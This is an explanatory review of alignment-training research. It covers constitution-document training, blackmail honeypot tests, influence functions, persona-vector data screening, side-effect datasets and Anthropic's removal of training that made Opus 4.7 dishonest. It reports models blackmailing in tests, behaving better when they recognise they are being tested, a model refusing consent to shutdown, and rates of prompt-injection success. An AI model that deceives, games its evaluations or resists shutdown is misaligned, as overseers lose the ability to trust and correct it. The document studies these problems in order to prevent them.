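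To compare documents with chats, the researchers turned each document into a conversation in which the user asked a question and the assistant answered with a lightly reworded version of the text. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the conversations, and were less likely to invent parts of it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

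The researchers think documents work better because a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, whereas chats mostly teach it how to use those facts. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that they are true, but may also teach it to make up facts about that subject. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand the reason.

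*Believe It or Not* provides further evidence that documents can teach a model more than the wording of a claim. Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 40,000 documents about each invented fact. After training on documents which said that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, the model used this temperature in code for a smart oven and in estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept such beliefs when presented with another model's arguments against them. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the same description. Beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were less stable.

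In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But they had been trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved each score separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what Claude's values are without fully adopting them.

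### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

To find out whether the improvements would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on the constitution documents, then respectively on ordinary fine-tuning data, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and high-quality answers about the model's values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness. The models that were better aligned at the start of this stage remained so throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving admirably.

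This was a favourable test, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The effect of documents about AI mostly faded in OpenAI's experiment, where reinforcement learning included no safety training. This difference in rewards may partly explain the different results. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encouraged it.

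The researchers also tried to close the gap between chats and tool use in the reinforcement learning tasks. The original tasks were mostly harmful requests in chat, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers left each request unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task. Even so, mixing these versions in with the originals made the honeypot scores improve faster, by a small but significant amount.

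The odds account predicts this, since a refusal is evidence against a chat-only rule whenever tools are available, even if the model doesn't use them. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so some or all of the effect could come from the more varied system prompts.

### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which differed from the training scenarios. Training on scenarios close to the honeypots improved scores on the honeypots but not on this assessment, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

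The same thing happened in released models. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Training of this kind can make a test less informative. If a well-aligned model passes a test with probability 0.95 and a badly aligned one with probability 0.20, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is well aligned by 4.75. Training on similar scenarios might raise these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.95. Both models would then pass more often, but a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.04, so it would be almost no evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

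Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score should be read with some caution, because Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic also withheld the full results from that model's system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, because the model often said that it recognised the tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports a similar problem with Sonnet 4.5, which generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test.

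*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other kinds of misconduct in Claude models that no longer blackmail anyone in the original test. It also notes that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports in the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

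This objection applies less to the original experiments than to the scores of the released models. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included them. The advice data were also quite unlike the tests. But a model may recognise that a situation is artificial even if its training data never described it, and the three scenarios cover only a small part of what an agent could do.

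A score of zero also leaves no room to measure further improvement. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried to test a prompting method on blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios, but two Claude models, a small version of GPT-5.4 and a version of Grok 4.1 never took the harmful action. There were only three runs per setting, but the researchers suspect that developers' training now covers these well-known scenarios. If models from several companies refuse, a zero for Claude does not by itself show that Anthropic's method is responsible.

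### Evidence from other laboratories

Kutasov and colleagues caution that their results may depend on Anthropic's models, data and tests. Google DeepMind researchers adapted the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. They wrote a list of good traits, then trained the model on documents about Gemini having these traits, on chats in which it showed them, or on both. Each chat was a single exchange of advice. They used four tests to check whether the model would behave well in very different situations, such as acting as a therapist to a client with delusions or working as an agent under threat of replacement.

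Training on the chats improved the results in all four tests, and training on the documents helped in most of them. This is useful independent evidence that conversations about advice can influence behaviour in situations far from the training data. The researchers did not compare chats with and without explanations, so the results don't test the claim about reasons. They agreed that critique and rewriting was the most important stage to get right, but they based this on experience, not an ablation.

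Training on the documents was much more effective than training on the chats at getting the model to name the traits. But early versions of the model that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers also spent weeks on documents that failed to help and often severely damaged the model's abilities. In the end, starting from a model without post-training seemed to help, as did explaining how to balance the traits against one another and when not to apply them.

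Training on the chats also had side effects. The researchers had included examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of an unclear request. Each was reasonable on its own, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The chats contained no tool calls, and the model sometimes became worse at using tools. In a safety test, failure to use a tool can look like a refusal to cause harm, so a better score may partly reflect lost ability. Google DeepMind found that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped to prevent such problems.

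Kutasov and colleagues hoped that if a model was first trained on text about a whole character, fine-tuning it on a few of the character's traits would make it show the others too. Baines and colleagues tested a similar idea with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about eight unusual rules of the language, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated four of those rules. After fine-tuning, the models followed those four rules more often but the other four less often than before.

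Programming rules are arbitrary, so seeing a model follow one gives little reason to expect it to follow another, but honesty and respect for oversight may be more closely linked. Anthropic tried to create such links with documents stating that AI systems which follow one part of the constitution also follow the others. Still, the Python result makes it risky to assume that a model will follow every principle described in its training documents.

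Training directly on behaviour can also have broad effects without training on documents first. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations to an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations. Behaviour improved in other areas even when the added conversations were only about health.

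This limits what we can conclude from the weak result of Anthropic's 10,000 refusals. Those examples all had a similar structure and came from the model's own responses, whereas the OpenAI conversations covered many situations and rewarded better responses than the model usually gave. Variety and quality may therefore explain part of the effect that Kutasov and colleagues attribute to reasons. But the OpenAI study does not rule out a role for reasons, since one of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking.

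The same training made the model harder to corrupt through later fine-tuning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on inaccurate medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than that of a comparison model. But the comparison model was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the conversations about good traits.

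## Tracing behaviour to its data and predicting side effects before training

When a trained model shows an unwanted behaviour, its developer needs to know which training examples caused it. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed. TURF, the tool that matched Tülu 3's mistakes to similar training responses, finds likely causes but does not estimate their effects. Developers can measure an example's effect directly by removing it and training again, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much compute. Other methods try to predict the result without retraining, and some can be used before any training.

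### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if its training data contained one more copy of an example. Frank Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that training on N examples has given a model the weights θ. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and let f(θ) measure the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of a certain reply. The influence of z on f is then

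influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Adding a copy of z should change f by about influence(z)/N, and removing one should change it by the same amount in the other direction.

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the example's loss, which points in the direction that raises that loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so the inverse of H shrinks the movement. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, the same gradient moves the weights only a hundredth as far. The first term, ∇f(θ), converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

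The formula works well in simple cases. For example, a model might have a single weight, which is its prediction for every input, and a loss of half the squared error. The best weight is then the average of the examples. If 99 examples average 5 and the developer adds one with the value 15, the new example's gradient is −10 and H is 1. The formula predicts that the weight will rise by 10/99, or 0.101, and the true rise is 0.100.

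Neural networks do not meet the formula's assumptions. The formula requires a single best set of weights, but many sets may fit equally well (underspecification), and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore used a modified Hessian and reinterpreted the result as an estimate of what would happen if a developer trained the finished model a little more on the example, while penalising changes to its weights and its other outputs. This may differ from the effect of including the example from the start, and the researchers expect the estimate to miss any large reorganisation of the model during training.

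### What influence functions found in language models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute for a language model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million. They still had to leave out some of each model's components and could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

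One test examined a reply in which an AI assistant said that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These texts shared few words with the reply but had the same theme of wanting to go on living.

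Larger models also generalised more abstractly across languages. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the same English texts still influenced it, and more strongly in larger models. But the influence functions were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

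The researchers concluded that this kind of role-play comes mainly from imitating similar examples, and they found no sign of sophisticated planning. The evidence fits the persona account, but the influence calculations could not detect any contribution from fine-tuning. They used models that had only been pretrained, whereas a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence on a typical reply, but even the most influential texts each have only a small effect. A developer is therefore unlikely to change such a reply by deleting a single document.

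Later tests cast doubt on the influence estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may stop too early, and the definition of influence in terms of changes to the weights, since even a large change need not affect what a model does. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several more studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

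### Influence on a concept instead of one reply

An influence function usually takes a particular reply as its target, so it may pick out training examples that merely share the reply's wording or incidental subject matter. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reply with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The formula stays the same, except that f now measures how far the activations lie along this direction.

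In one answer, a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The standard version traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept influence traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which came almost entirely from the harmful part of the data.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. This substantially lowered the models' scores for the trait in every case, and concept influence always worked better than standard influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model much worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the "evil"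 score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full mix and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

Different attribution methods can rank the same data differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that methods based on a trait direction agreed with one another more than most of them agreed with standard influence functions. It warns that using a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Retraining without the suspected examples is a better check than ranking the data again with another method.

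### Why every example can look harmless

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one example can be misleading. Google DeepMind researchers point out that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few examples. If any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour, removing a few examples has no effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that n examples carry a faint trace of a habit, and that training on them produces the habit with probability

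p = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 1,000 such examples, p is 99.996 per cent. Removing one lowers it by about 0.00004 percentage points, so every example looks harmless. Removing 500 still leaves p at 99.3 per cent, and removing 900 leaves it at 63 per cent. The effects of removing each example on its own add up to only 0.04 points, but removing all 1,000 would eliminate the habit. A score for a group of examples underestimates the group's effect in the same way if it is just the sum of the individual scores.

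Attribution worked for Kowal and colleagues because their harmless examples did not teach the trait, but it mostly failed for Rosser and Lee, since almost any fine-tuning data brought out Olmo's assistant habits.

Swapping responses in the training data can reveal an effect that deleting examples misses. In Gemini, replacing the responses to role-play prompts with another model's largely prevented blackmail, while removing those prompts did not. Google DeepMind's researchers note that a swap also changes the model more than a deletion does, which makes the effect easier to measure. Developers can swap a large share of the responses without leaving a small dataset that the model might overfit. But each swap requires another training run.

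Attribution may be more useful for explaining a behaviour than for choosing new data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples with the most influence on a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A developer has to learn why those examples mattered before deciding what to add.

### Screening data with persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to screen fine-tuning data in advance in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. It can be found by comparing the average activations for responses that show the trait with those for responses that do not. The screening then takes three steps:

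1. For each training prompt x, have the model write its own response y′ before any fine-tuning.
2. Measure how far the activations for the training response y lie along the persona vector v, and do the same for y′.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, and flag the examples with the largest differences.

Writing a(x, y) for the average activations on a response, the score is

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

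The subtraction matters because a response can express a trait without teaching it. Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's speech, and the training response scores 3.2 for evil. If the model's own speech would score 3.1, the difference is 0.1, and training on the example should change little. If an equally evil response follows a request for cooking advice, where the model's own answer would score 0.2, the difference is 3.0. Insecure code is less harmful to train on when the prompt asks for it, for much the same reason.

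Kowal and colleagues show that this score roughly approximates concept influence. It leaves out the Hessian, and so treats all directions in the weights as equally easy to change. It also ignores differences in how the weights affect the training prompt and the test prompt. With these shortcuts, the projection difference took 142 seconds on 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian. A simpler version, which skips the model's own responses and just measures a(x, y) along v, took 57 seconds.

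In Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests, these scores predicted a model's behaviour better for some datasets than for others. Both fast methods beat standard influence functions on bad medical advice and offensive opinions, which resembled the questions used to test for evil. On mathematics problems with wrong solutions, which were unlike those questions, the simpler version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A reader can often guess the effect of openly bad advice, so developers need screening more for data like the mathematics problems, where it was weakest.

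They also screened OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent that the simpler version rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The model was not very harmful to begin with, so the more striking result may be that 5 per cent of the data improved instruction following as much as the full set did.

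Screening assumes that a direction found before fine-tuning still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for one model, Olmo 3 7B. Directions taken from early in its pretraining could still strengthen the corresponding traits in the finished assistant.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to choose which traits to measure. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors in Qwen3.6-27B to compare two sets of training texts that taught the same seven false facts in different ways. Only sycophancy distinguished the two sets for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected the misalignment they were looking for. They also note that the method cannot flag a problem that nobody anticipated. For example, a developer checking the list of old bird names for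 evil would have had no reason to check it for a 19th-century persona.

### How well people and models predict side effects

If unexpected effects cannot all be listed in advance, an expert or another model could instead read the data and predict them. Only a few dozen known cases were available to test such predictions until November 2026, when Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, released 6,575 small datasets with side effects. Training on each one makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

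Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of 64 datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four participants who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions. The participants saw ten examples at first, could open all 150 or so, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

Many datasets turned out to cause more than one behaviour, so Ye and colleagues counted any of them as a correct answer. They also report results for the stricter test of naming the intended behaviour:

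| Who predicted | Any behaviour the dataset causes | The intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The model did much better than the researchers on both measures, but the 86 per cent figure overstates its skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. Ye and colleagues think this effect is so common because fine-tuning makes the model more willing to discuss shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. Always answering "resisting shutdown" would have been right about two thirds of the time, slightly more often than the researchers were, so the stricter measure is a better guide to whether a predictor understands a particular dataset. Larger models were not consistently better at the task.

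Some evidence suggests that side effects can be predicted from the data. Ye and colleagues measured the side effects in a model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same datasets. In 72 per cent of cases, the behaviour became more common in all five, so the effects must depend largely on the data and not on a quirk of one model. Effects that were harder to predict carried over less reliably. Among the datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors had identified, 53 per cent affected all five models, compared with 84 per cent of those that the auditors got right.

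These figures do not measure how well anyone can judge ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues looked specifically for datasets with unexpected effects. Most of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the researchers retrained a model. The datasets are also tiny compared with a real post-training mix.

Every dataset in the study had a side effect, and the participants knew it, so the results give no rate of false alarms. This matters a great deal when harmful datasets are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 has a serious side effect, and that a screen catches 86 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the others. The share of flagged datasets that are really harmful is then

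0.0086 / (0.0086 + 0.099) ≈ 8%

A developer would have to investigate about twelve datasets to find one with a real problem. That may still be worthwhile if each investigation is a small training run.

### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic found a side effect of this kind in its own training. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues report that the data looked ordinary and that the problem was discovered after Opus 4.7 was released.

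In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misconduct there, but it earned less. Scammers fooled it more easily, and it negotiated worse deals with other agents. The removed training had evidently taught useful skills as well as dishonesty.

Opus 4.8 was also less resistant to prompt injection in most tests. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards:

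| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, at least one success in 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Programming, single attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Operating a computer, single attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Using a web browser, share of attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.8 in the browser test, but professional attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts it at a disadvantage. In the programming test, the difference between the models almost disappeared when the attacker had 200 attempts. Anthropic says its additional safeguards close the gap in practice, but with them, single attacks on a model operating a computer still succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time for Opus 4.8 and 0.6 per cent for Opus 4.7.

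Removing the business training may have lowered resistance to prompt injection, since part of that training dealt with hostile agents. Anthropic makes this connection for scams and negotiation, but not for prompt injection. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, and the company reports no ablation that changes only this training. Opus 4.8 was much more honest than Opus 4.7 in several tests, but for the same reason, the removal may explain only part of that improvement.

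Screening with persona vectors might not have caught the problem. Anthropic discusses the removed training as one of its "training environments", a term that usually refers to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model writes the responses itself, so before training there are no outside responses to compare with its own. A developer would have to check the high-reward responses during training, or first train a small model in the environment and test it for dishonesty. Anthropic is now working on training that improves business skills without making the model less ethical.
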